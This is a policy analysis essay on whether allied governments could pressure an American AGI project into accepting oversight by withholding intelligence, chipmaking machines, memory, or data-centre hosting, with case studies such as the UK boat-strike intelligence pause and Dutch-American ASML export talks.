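The United States began attacking suspected drug boats on 2 September 2025. For years, Britain had helped find such boats using intelligence assets in its Caribbean territories. It usually sent the information to a multinational task force in Florida, and the US Coast Guard then boarded the boats, seized the drugs and detained the crews. On 11 November CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing this intelligence more than a month earlier (Bertrand, 2025, *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*).

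Britain was one of four governments that had reportedly limited their help or set conditions on it:

| Government | What it did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean | Unnamed sources |
| Canada | Kept working with the Coast Guard but told Washington not to use its intelligence for strikes | Unnamed sources, and a public statement that its operation was separate |
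| Colombia | Ordered its law enforcement intelligence to suspend dealings with American security agencies until the strikes stopped | A public order from President Gustavo Petro |
| Netherlands | Shared less with Washington, including on Russia | The heads of both intelligence services |

The Dutch decision had more to do with American politics than with boats. In DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US*, the service chiefs link their caution to President Trump's increasingly autocratic course and say events inside the United States had never before directly shaped the relationship. They were also worried about human rights and the political use of their intelligence.

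It is unclear how fully Colombia's agencies carried out Petro's order. As late as March 2026 the Atlantic Council wrote only that Britain, Colombia and Canada "may have stopped or adjusted" what they shared.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the CNN report "false" without saying what was wrong with it. Downing Street did not deny it, according to Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes*. The British government had good reason to deny a false story about a quarrel with its closest ally, so the report is probably right in substance. The pause covered one subject, and there is no evidence that Britain stopped sharing other intelligence.

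#### Why sharing could be unlawful

Bertrand's sources said Britain considered the strikes illegal and did not want to be complicit. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* (2025) explains how a government could become complicit merely by passing on a boat's location.

The argument begins with the claim that the killings themselves break international law. The Trump administration argues that it is in an armed conflict with the drug cartels and may attack traffickers as enemy combatants. Three law professors reply in Just Security that the laws of war do not apply, because drug trafficking is not armed violence and the gangs lack organised armed forces. Ordinary human rights law applies instead, and it allows killing only as a last resort against a grave threat. The Coast Guard had been stopping such boats without killing the crews.

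The second step is Article 16 of the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility. A state that helps another commit a wrongful act shares responsibility if it knows the circumstances and the same obligation binds both states. Britain is bound by the right to life, and sharing a boat's position can contribute directly to a strike on it. After about twenty strikes and an open American promise of more, no government sharing such information could plausibly say it didn't know how the United States might use it.

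The authors concede that the governments may have acted on political rather than legal advice, and doubt that assurances from Washington would reduce the legal risk enough. That is a problem for Canada, which relied on attaching a condition to its intelligence, much as Britain did to its bases in 2026, but can hardly tell afterwards which report led to which strike.

#### The strikes went on

The British pause began by early October 2025, and that month was the deadliest of the campaign, with 45 deaths. The strikes had killed 123 people by the end of 2025 and 249 by 30 November 2026. These figures come from a running count by the Washington Office on Latin America, a human rights group, cited in Drug War Chronicle's *US Boat Strike Kills Six After Month-Long Pause* (2026). The Associated Press counts at least 246 deaths in 73 disclosed strikes, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills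 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026).

Deaths fell from about 31 a month in the last four months of 2025 to about 11 a month in 2026. But December 2025 was the second deadliest month, long after Britain had stopped sharing intelligence, so that loss is unlikely to explain much of the decline. At least 152 of the deaths were in the eastern Pacific, where British listening posts in the Caribbean would probably have helped little. The US military still cited "confirmed intelligence" for the latest strike, without saying where it came from.

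Britain's decision therefore protected British officials from complicity but did not visibly protect anyone on the boats. It may also have hindered the Coast Guard's drug seizures, which Britain still wanted.

Himes and Castro (2025), two Democrats on the House intelligence committee, wrote to the director of national intelligence asking whether the reports were true, what the damage was and how she planned to limit it. A refusal could influence policy this way, by giving American critics evidence that a policy damages cooperation with allies. But this works only if the refusal becomes public, and Britain had kept quiet about its own.

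### The American pause in Ukraine

In March 2025, during a confrontation between Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, the United States stopped giving Ukraine intelligence for its war against Russia. The sharing resumed about a week later, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Washington was also holding back weapons, so the intelligence cut was only part of the pressure.

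Ukraine used American intelligence every day to choose targets and warn of attacks, so it felt the loss at once and knew who had caused it. When Britain withheld reports on boats, by contrast, the Americans could look for the boats themselves. The United States can also withhold intelligence in return, and European services depend heavily on American satellites and intercepts. In the bargaining test, that threat adds to *R*, the retaliation a refusing ally expects.

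The pause harmed Washington in the longer term. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) reports that cooperation with Ukraine has improved but that Ukraine and its allies now know it can stop at any time. In October 2026, Euronews was still discussing a possible second cut-off in *Could the US cut Ukraine off from vital military intelligence again?* (2026). Sweden's parliament has cleared the way for a new civilian foreign intelligence agency, and Japan is creating a central intelligence body. Both countries have other reasons, including Russia's war and foreign spying, but such agencies would also make their governments less afraid of an American cut-off.

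### What allied intelligence would be worth to an AGI project

The leaders of an American AGI project would want to know how close their rivals were to AGI, especially those in China. Allies near China, or with companies in the chip trade, might learn things that American agencies had missed. Withholding that intelligence could easily backfire on an ally that wanted the project to move more slowly and under closer oversight.

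Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China is close behind, and would accept delay and outside inspection only if that chance were below 20 per cent. An ally has intelligence that is right nine times out of ten. If the ally reports that China is far behind, the chance falls to 10 per cent and Washington accepts inspection. If the ally reports that China is close, the chance rises to 90 per cent and Washington races ahead, as it would have done without the report. Sharing the intelligence therefore raises the chance that Washington accepts inspection from zero to 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the report would be less persuasive if Washington suspected the ally of playing down China's progress to get the delay it wanted.

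Allied services could also warn of attempts to steal a model. A trained model is a set of computer files, so a thief who copies them gets the result of the training without paying for it. An ally that learned of a planned theft could threaten to withhold the warning unless it was given the right to inspect the project. But if the theft succeeded, the ally would face a second project that it could not inspect either, probably run by someone less friendly. Its gain from refusing, *G*, would be negative, so Washington would have little reason to believe the threat.

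The complicity argument that supported the British pause would be hard to reuse against an AGI project, because complicity requires a wrongful act and building a powerful AI system does not in itself breach international law. An ally might have a case if the project used the ally's intelligence to pick targets for unlawful strikes, but that would justify withholding the intelligence behind those strikes, not demanding oversight of the whole project.

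#### Withdrawing government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, largely through voluntary arrangements with their developers. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a company may lack, so their findings have some value to an American project. Britain could threaten to stop testing. The developer would then lose an independent check and some reassurance for its customers, but it could turn to its own staff, private evaluators or American government testers. Britain would lose one of its few direct ways to learn what the models can do. It would have more leverage if a developer needed the test results to sell or deploy a model, because refusing to test would then delay the sale or deployment.

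For the most part, withholding intelligence or testing would leave both sides knowing less without forcing Washington to accept oversight. The United States has more sources of its own than any ally, and the allies most worried about AGI would lose information they need themselves.

Germany's experience suggests a more modest use for withholding intelligence. After Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about American surveillance, it emerged that Germany's foreign intelligence service had helped the NSA monitor European officials. Germany temporarily halted some of the internet surveillance it carried out at the NSA's request. When cooperation resumed, the Americans had to make their requests more formally, and both sides accepted tighter auditing. These checks lasted, but they covered only what Germany's own service did for the Americans.

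An ally might gain more by offering new help than by withdrawing existing help. It could propose a joint effort to protect American models from theft, in exchange for seeing the results of safety tests. If Washington declined, neither side would lose intelligence it already receives. Washington should concede at most what the new help is worth to it, which might be enough for access to test results but probably not for an enforceable right to object to a training run.

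## Chips: the Dutch-American talks over lithography machines and what they imply

Washington can replace much of the intelligence its allies provide, but an American AI project cannot train a model without chips, and no country makes the most advanced chips alone. The historian Chris Miller argues in *AI Supply Chains*, a summary of his talk to the Japanese research institute RIETI, that even the United States and China are far from making all their own chip technology.

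In November 2022 the United States was pressing the Netherlands to limit sales of chipmaking machines to China. Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, said Washington could not simply impose the limits "because the Americans need us too." *Challenges to Chokepoints* (2026), an interview study signed "Dylan", is the most direct test so far of whether that need gave the Dutch any leverage.

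### Who holds each step

American companies such as Nvidia design most AI chips, using specialised American software. A factory then builds the circuits on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, one layer at a time. For each layer, a lithography machine shines a pattern of light onto a coating on the wafer. The coating is washed away in that pattern, and chemicals etch the circuit into the exposed areas. Shorter wavelengths of light print finer patterns.

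Most of these machines come from ASML, a company in Veldhoven, the Netherlands. Its deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and their only competitors are made by Japan's Nikon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light of 13.5 nanometres and are made only by ASML. Canon, another Japanese company, has worked for years on stamping patterns onto the wafer instead, but the stamps wear out.

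Taiwan's TSMC is the main manufacturer of advanced chips. Taiwan makes 62 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and virtually all AI chips, according to Lawfare. TSMC also packages the chips, joining each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. South Korean companies make most of that memory, and AI chips used more than 90 per cent of the world's output in 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. Japan supplies chipmaking chemicals and equipment, and the investment company State Street describes Asian firms as near-monopolists in both fields.

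Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

American export controls normally apply to goods leaving the United States, but the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) extends them to goods that may never have been there. Washington names a type of product and a destination, such as advanced chipmaking equipment bound for China. A foreign company that makes the product with American technology or software needs an American licence to send it there. If it ships without one, it risks penalties and the loss of its American suppliers. The Economist, quoted by the news site Domino Theory, wrote that the rule lets Washington claim jurisdiction over nearly all the world's chip factories, because nearly all of them use American tools that are hard to replace.

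A related rule, called de minimis, normally exempts foreign goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. If Washington sets that share at zero, a single such part brings the product under American control.

ASML would find it very hard to escape either rule. The US Department of Energy funded some of the research behind EUV lithography. When Congress cut the money in 1996, Intel formed a consortium to continue the work, which merged in 1999 with a European consortium that ASML had set up. Tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. In 2001 ASML bought the leading American lithography company, Silicon Valley Group.

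Dylan reports that ASML still makes its EUV machines under a Department of Energy licence. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the light sources in San Diego. Each light source has more than 450,000 parts and uses a laser from the German company Trumpf. Another subsidiary, in San Jose, makes tools for finding defects. ASML's machines also contain chips that American companies designed.

### The controls, 2019 to 2024

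The Netherlands had already restricted ASML once under American pressure. In 2019 it dropped the licence for exporting EUV machines to China before ASML had shipped any, according to Bocconi University's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*. The later talks were about the older DUV immersion machines, which both governments defined partly by overlay, a measure of how far each layer of a chip is out of line with the one below.

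| Date | Government | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Controlled 11 types of American chipmaking equipment |
| January 2023 | Both, with Japan | Reached an unpublished deal to limit exports to China |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Required licences for DUV immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less |
| October 2023 | United States | Set de minimis at zero for machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres, if meant for making advanced chips |
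| January 2024 | Netherlands | Revoked licences for two of the newest models |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Required its own licences for the machines Washington had covered in October 2023 |
| December 2024 | United States | Used the FDPR to control re-exports of ASML machines from third countries |

In October 2023 the US government was claiming authority over lithography machines that a Dutch company assembled in the Netherlands. The Dutch government regained control of licensing them eleven months later, but only by adopting the American limits.

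### What the former officials said

Dylan, a Harvard scholar who previously led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, spent a few weeks researching the talks and interviewing senior former officials from both governments who took part. Dylan treats ASML as a "most likely" case for leverage because it is about as strong a chokepoint as a middle power (a state with real economic or military weight that is neither the United States nor China) could hope to hold. If even ASML gave its government no leverage, weaker chokepoints are unlikely to give any.

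Dylan coded the interviews on three points: whether the Dutch would have acted on the same timeline without American pressure, what gave them leverage, and why the United States did not use the FDPR sooner. On the last point, Dylan counted any reason that appeared at least once in a transcript. The coding shows which reasons people raised but not how much each one mattered.

The answers on the first point supported the view that the Dutch acted because of American pressure. One former US official said "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to". The controls were also costly for the Dutch, since China accounted for 70 per cent of ASML's DUV immersion sales in 2024.

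On the third point, none of the former US officials named fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back. Some worried that allies would redesign their products without American parts, which would weaken the FDPR in the long run. But the main reason was President Biden's commitment to seeking allies' voluntary cooperation. Officials described the FDPR as easy to impose, and one called it a "pistol on the table". Several thought in hindsight they should have moved faster.

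This is good evidence that the officials did not worry much about a Dutch cut-off, but weaker evidence that Dutch cooperation had no value to them. Former officials may prefer to remember their restraint as principle rather than caution, and a country can have influence because Washington wants its goodwill. That influence has limits, since New Zealand lost its security guarantee after refusing an American warship in 1985.

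### How much influence the Dutch had

The Dutch did get some things they wanted. The American controls of October 2022 hurt American equipment makers, especially Lam Research, and addressed a Dutch complaint that American tools were helping Chinese factories manage without EUV. Alan Estevez, the commerce official in charge, said the controls showed that the United States had "skin in the game" and called them a "down payment" on what it would do. After the January 2023 deal, the Dutch also let ASML keep shipping DUV immersion machines to China for about a year. China's share of ASML's total sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

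Dylan gives a less flattering account of both. The United States would not have imposed the first controls unless it had expected them to hold back Chinese chipmaking, and the two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance. When American officials discovered how many machines ASML was shipping, the Dutch revoked the licences. One American official diplomatically suggested that the Dutch commitment had been "garbled or misunderstood".

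The extra shipments also show that the Dutch government did not fully control its chokepoint. The volume surprised the government, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte reportedly reprimanded ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink. According to an American official, Wennink had blamed the government when the Americans complained. A government that wanted to use ASML's machines as leverage would first have to get ASML to cooperate.

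The economists Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk make a stronger case for Dutch influence. According to Tech Policy Press, they argue that if Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep advanced machines out of China, Europe has leverage. Bond University likewise describes the Netherlands as holding the most important lever in the contest. The reply in Tech Policy Press is that each EU member controls its own export licensing, so the leverage is Dutch rather than European, and that the Netherlands has only ever used its power over ASML to do what Washington asked.

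Dutch compliance has had limits, though. The Washington think tank CNAS complained in April 2026, in *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China*, that ASML was still selling equipment to Chinese companies and servicing their machines. The Dutch therefore kept part of the trade for more than three years after the deal. It is hard to tell from the outcome alone whether this was due to ASML's importance or American patience.

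### The bill in Congress

Under the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, allies would have to bring their controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones or face US restrictions, and ASML could no longer service machines it had already sold to Chinese customers, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). Allies would have 150 days to comply, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026).

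The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", but he also said the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass. In early December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026). The vote may be postponed until the new year (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

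This extends Dylan's evidence beyond the Biden administration. The Dutch have more reason to threaten Washington now than in 2023, because the bill could end ASML's business in China, which the company expects to provide about a fifth of its sales this year. They also need that business less, since demand for AI chips lifted ASML's quarterly profit to €5 billion. Yet in public they have lobbied and protested without threatening to withhold machines from anyone.

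### What the talks did not test

There were probably few interviews, and the post previews a longer paper that does not seem to have been published yet. A bigger difficulty is that the talks concerned sales to China, while allies seeking oversight of AGI would have to withhold something from the United States.

In 2023 the Dutch could only refuse to help the United States restrict sales to another country. Washington could work around a refusal because the FDPR let it impose much the same restriction itself. But the rule can only forbid sales, so the United States couldn't use it to force deliveries if the Dutch stopped ASML from supplying machines to the factories that make American AI chips. It would have to retaliate instead, perhaps by holding back Cymer's light sources. Nobody would then get new EUV machines, an outcome Dylan calls "mutually assured destruction at best".

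A Dutch ban on lithography sales to the United States alone would achieve little, because most American AI chips are made in Taiwan. The Netherlands would also have to stop deliveries to TSMC, which would harm every TSMC customer. It could instead tell TSMC not to use new ASML machines for certain American customers, in a Dutch version of the US Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR). But TSMC would have little reason to side with a small country against its largest market.

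The Dutch also had modest stakes in the talks, because they were defending sales. A government that believed an AGI project endangered its own population would accept much greater losses, so its threats would be more believable. The talks are therefore limited evidence of how willing a government would be to use a chokepoint, even though ASML is where a chokepoint should be strongest.

### Three conditions for leverage

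Dylan concludes that a middle power must meet three conditions. It must control something the leading powers cannot easily replace. Cutting off access must harm the leading power more than the middle power. The middle power must also be able to survive escalation, whether in the same supply chain or in other fields such as finance and security, for as long as the dispute matters.

The Netherlands clearly meets the first condition. It probably fails the second, since a long stoppage could ruin ASML, and it looks weak on the third. If the two sides kept retaliating, one interviewee said, "it's hard to see the Dutch winning out". The United States added another possible punishment in June 2026, when it issued a directive restricting exports of frontier AI. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes the directive as closing a chokepoint, which led other countries to look for alternative suppliers.

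The second condition is stricter than it needs to be, because in the bargaining test a government decides whether to refuse by weighing its own gains and losses, not Washington's. New Zealand almost certainly lost more from its quarrel with the United States than the United States did, and it did not give way. Comparing losses matters more for whether Washington gives in, but the comparison should be between what Washington loses without the supply and what it loses by accepting oversight.

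guywj, in *The Limits of Leverage*, adds a difficulty that applies even to a country meeting all three conditions. ASML improves its machines by working closely with a handful of customers, so cutting off one of them would weaken the company's technical lead. It would also push the customer to find a substitute. The writer compares using a chokepoint to a bee's sting, which the bee loses by using it.

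### How fast a refusal would bite

Compute was growing quickly in 2026, so an interruption in chip supply would soon leave an American project with much less than it had planned. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. If sales keep growing at that rate, total compute eventually doubles at the same pace. If no new chips arrive, the share of planned compute available after *t* months is therefore 2^(−*t*/9).

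Cutting off new lithography machines would take much longer to have the same effect, because factories would keep making chips with the machines they already have. The table compares a complete stop in new chips with two versions of a stop in new machines. In the first, chip output stays at its current level from the first day. In the second, output grows as planned for another year, using machines already installed or on their way, and then levels off.

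| Months after the refusal | No new chips | No new machines, output level at once | No new machines, output level after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 85% | 100% |
| 18 | 25% | 60% | 92% |
| 27 | 13% | 38% | 68% |
| 36 | 6% | 24% | 45% |

Both versions of the lithography machine cutoff probably overstate its effect, because designers would keep getting more computing power out of each wafer and TSMC could switch some production from phone chips to AI chips.

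Withdrawing ASML's engineers might work faster than withholding new machines, because output could start to fall rather than level off. The engineers are stationed alongside the installed machines, and some repairs to the EUV light source require skills that people learn only by doing the repairs. The MATCH Act's ban on servicing would use the same method against China. Dutch leverage depends heavily on how long an EUV machine would run well without ASML's engineers, which is uncertain.

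#### What would soften a stop

Even a complete stop in chip deliveries would not immediately slow the growth of running compute. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 buyers had acquired the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, but only about 16 million were running. The lower figure assumes a three-month lag between sale and use. With that lag, running compute would keep growing for three months after deliveries stopped, and would be half of what had been planned for that date after twelve months instead of nine.

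An American project could also take chips from other uses. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of those 16 million H100-equivalents. If 72 per cent of the total was in the United States, the country had about 11.5 million. Giving all of them to the three companies would almost triple their compute, an increase that would normally take about fourteen months. It would also disrupt search, advertising and every other business that uses the chips, but a government that considered AGI decisive might order it.

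Installed chips typically last three to six years, according to Epoch AI. Because most of them are new, few would wear out soon. About a fifth of those in use would wear out in the first eighteen months if every chip lasted three years, and only about 1 per cent if every chip lasted six.

Better methods would also let a project do more with the chips it had. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low estimate, better methods and new chips together multiply effective compute by about 7.5 a year, and better methods alone would still triple it. At the high estimate, the two together multiply it by 150, and better methods alone by 60. Stopping the supply of chips would thus remove a little under half the growth, measured in doublings, at the low estimate and less than a fifth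 at the high one. The true effect could be larger, since researchers need chips to test new methods.

If the refusal ended, the project would catch up. Suppose chip deliveries stop for nine months, leaving the project nine months behind, and then resume at the originally planned rate. Nine months after they resume, the project has three-quarters of its planned compute and is less than four months behind. After another nine months, it is less than two months behind. If the refusing country had kept making chips and stored them, the project could recover almost at once.

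### Forecasts and American factories

Whether any of this would be fast enough depends on when AGI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial, deliberate slowdown. DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026).

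If the first forecast is right, withholding lithography machines would be useless. Even if the supply of new chips stopped completely at the start of 2027, about 40 per cent of planned compute would be available at the end of that year, and the existing chips might be enough. On Hassabis's timetable, a complete stop in new chips would leave between 6 and 16 per cent of planned compute when AGI was due. That might delay the project considerably, though better methods would make up part of the loss. If only the supply of lithography machines stopped, starting now, about three-quarters of planned compute would probably still be available after two years.

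The United States could not build enough factories in that time to make up for a halt in chip supplies. CNAS (2026) notes that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Planned investments should give the United States almost 30 per cent of the world's capacity for chips below 10 nanometres by 2032, according to an industry estimate in Taipei Times (2025). The shorter forecasts have AGI arriving before then. If AGI takes until the 2030s, however, Taiwan's leverage will shrink as the American factories open. ASML's leverage could grow, because those factories will also need its machines.

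Washington would also fear that halting sales only to American buyers would let China catch up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of AI compute since 2022 at about 10 per cent and the United States' at 72 per cent. If American compute stopped growing and China's kept doubling every nine months, China would need more than two years to catch up. It would probably take longer if China relied on its own chips, since Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chipmaker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Washington would have more reason to worry if the refusing countries supplied China instead.

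### Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

Taiwan is the only country that could stop most new AI chips by itself, but it may also be the country that would risk the most by doing so. It relies on American weapons and the possibility of American help against a Chinese attack. Saudi Arabia gave in to Washington in 2026 after the United States reportedly threatened to delay missile interceptors, and Taiwan would be even more vulnerable to such a threat. TSMC also depends on American customers, including Nvidia, Apple and AMD. Cutting off the United States would give Americans less reason to defend Taiwan, weakening the "silicon shield" that some people think its chips provide because a war would cut off the world's supply.

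South Korea could act almost as quickly by withholding memory. Demand for high-bandwidth memory exceeds supply, so chipmakers are unlikely to have large reserves. But Micron, an American company, also makes this memory and would give American projects priority. South Korea also depends on American troops for its defence, and on both the United States and China for trade. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) treats this dependence on both powers as a source of leverage as well as a constraint, because forcing Korea to choose between them would hurt both. Korea did win temporary exemptions from the American chip controls of 2022 and 2023, which gave its companies time to adjust. This was a real concession, but the United States kept the controls themselves in place.

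In 2019 Japan used its position against South Korea by restricting exports of chipmaking chemicals, and South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers, according to Liu (2026) in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. Factories use up chemicals continually, so a Japanese refusal could hurt as soon as stocks ran down, far sooner than a halt in deliveries of lithography machines. The Korean response suggests that Japan would get one good chance to use this leverage before its customers began to replace Japanese suppliers.

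Suppliers might get more from watching the trade than from stopping it. *Sovereign by necessity* discusses the work of the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who distinguish between cutting a rival off from a network and monitoring what passes through it. Allied governments could use TSMC's orders and Korean memory sales to estimate how many new chips each American developer was getting. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. Governments could collect the order and sales data from their own companies without asking Washington or halting shipments. They would learn how large a project was becoming but not what it was training, and they would gain no right to object.

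## Data centres on allied soil

Chips also need a building, a power supply and a government that allows both, so a country that makes no chips can still host many of them. In some ways this resembles hosting an air base, because the host has foreign equipment worth billions of dollars on its territory and can set conditions on how the equipment is used or order its use to stop.

The bargains over bases and data centres differ, though. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the Gulf bases as the hosts' side of a compact in which the United States provided security (*The Limitations of Hard Power in Iran*). With data centres, the host has made the concessions. To get Nvidia's AI chips, the United Arab Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times (*UAE revises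 AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026).

A base is also valuable because of where it is. A fighter jet in Jordan can reach Iran far more easily than one in Texas, but a computer can train a model just as well in Texas as in Abu Dhabi.

### How much American compute is abroad

The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a proposal published by an Oxford institute. It counts the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries together.

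These counts cover only known clusters, which hold less than a tenth of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates exist worldwide. But Epoch AI's estimate from chip sales gives almost the same American share, 72 per cent, so the percentages are probably about right.

American companies also run many data centres in other countries. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States, some built and some only planned. In 2024 they asked an AI search tool the same question about each of 193 countries, checked the results by hand and found projects in 123. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the centre or provided its cloud services, and they used the money invested as a stand-in for compute. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects,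 but those projects accounted for 48 per cent of the investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American-operated ones accounted for 56 per cent of the investment.

The researchers found no operator for 36 per cent of the total value, so the American share could be anywhere from 48 to 84 per cent. Because they asked about "sovereign" projects, the kind governments promote as their own, they probably missed many ordinary American data centres. The data end in late 2024, before the large Gulf deals.

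Between 10 and 18 per cent of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, depending on which of the two sets of national shares is right. American companies run 56 per cent of that compute if none of the unknown operators are American, and 81 per cent if all of them are. On these assumptions, American companies have roughly 7 to 17 per cent of their AI compute abroad.

#### The large projects in late 2026

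The UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi is among the biggest data centre projects outside the United States, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads it. The first two buildings, with a capacity of 200 megawatts, were complete by early December, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026). At full size, the campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country does now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026).

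Europe has much less. *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), finds that Europe's major reported AI data centres together seem to hold less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. The European Union plans up to five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each, but by June 2026 nobody had started building one. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large AI cluster in operation.

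Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centres, mainly through satellite images and permits. In late November the five largest were all in the United States, and the two foreign examples it named were in Malaysia, which is not an American ally. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, drew 1,246 megawatts, about six times the capacity of the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi. The Gulf monarchies compete for American projects, so they may soon host more of this compute than the European democracies that might want to oversee it.

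### Training models and serving customers

Developers use compute to train models, run experiments and answer customers' requests. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the cost of serving customers rises with the number of users in each country, while training is one huge, concentrated expense however many people later use the model. A developer can therefore train wherever it finds enough electricity. It has more reason to serve customers near where they live, because distance adds delay and many countries require some data to stay within their borders. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that delay hardly matters for most uses yet, though it may matter for self-driving cars and industrial robots.

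American compute abroad is thus more likely to serve customers than to train frontier models. Serving customers and doing research overlap, since some research consists of running existing models. But an AGI project depends mainly on training and experiments, and both would continue if a host country closed a centre that serves customers.

The company would lose money, though. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt centre with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At that rate, closing 1 gigawatt for a year would cost about $24 billion. That is a large sum, but the biggest American technology companies were expected to spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026.

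### What a host could do

A host government has four main ways to put pressure on an operator:

| Step | When it takes effect | How the operator could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a permit or a power connection | Two to three and a half years later, when the centre would have opened | Build elsewhere |
| Write inspection terms into the licence | From the day the centre opens | Keep sensitive work out of the country |
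| Order a shutdown | Within hours | Move the work and appeal to Washington |
| Seize the equipment | Within hours or days | Delete the models and withdraw support |

**Permits and power.** Setbacks to data centre projects are already common in some countries. Richardson and colleagues found reports of setbacks for 27 per cent of projects in Ireland and 25 per cent in both the Netherlands and France, though these include shortages of money or customers as well as official obstacles.

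An ally's refusal to host a data centre takes a long time to reduce anyone's compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes 22 months from approval to operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. A developer that Germany turned away could finish sooner by building in the United States, if it had a site ready.

A refusal does more harm the later it comes. Each year of delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of its lifetime value. If the UAE turned a developer away at the start, building in the United States instead would take about two months longer. If it did so after a year of construction, the developer would be 14 months late and lose more than $600 million. Similarly, Saudi Arabia's refusal in May 2026 was effective because it came when American aircraft were already committed.

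Licence terms come closest to oversight. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government can more easily inspect and negotiate with a company that has invested in the country than with one that serves it from another continent. A licence could require the operator to record who uses the chips and report any large training run for as long as the centre operates.

A developer chooses what work to send to data centres in allied countries. If only one country inspected training runs, the developer could train elsewhere, and the inspectors would see little except customer traffic. Inspection would reveal much more if every country with enough power to host training runs required it, including the United States.

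**Shutdown.** A host government could have a centre's power cut within hours, most easily where the state owns the utilities, as in the UAE. On-site gas turbines would keep the chips running without the grid, but police could still enter and shut them down. If the host gave notice, the operator could copy its data and move the work abroad. The order would be harder to evade if both governments had agreed in advance on a way to disable the centre.

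Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare compute to oil. They think a country or bloc with even a single-digit share of world supply could do real damage if it could credibly take that share offline, much as members of the oil cartel OPEC can. But AI compute was doubling roughly every nine months in 2026, and oil importers cannot expand their own production that fast. At that rate, losing all the AI compute that American companies have abroad would set them back by about one to two and a half months. Losing the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would set them back by less than a week.

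**Seizure.** Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 per cent of the cost of building a data centre, so Stargate UAE, the $30 billion first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, would contain about $24 billion worth. A host that seized a centre would probably not get the models, because the operator could remotely delete the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and would still have copies at home.

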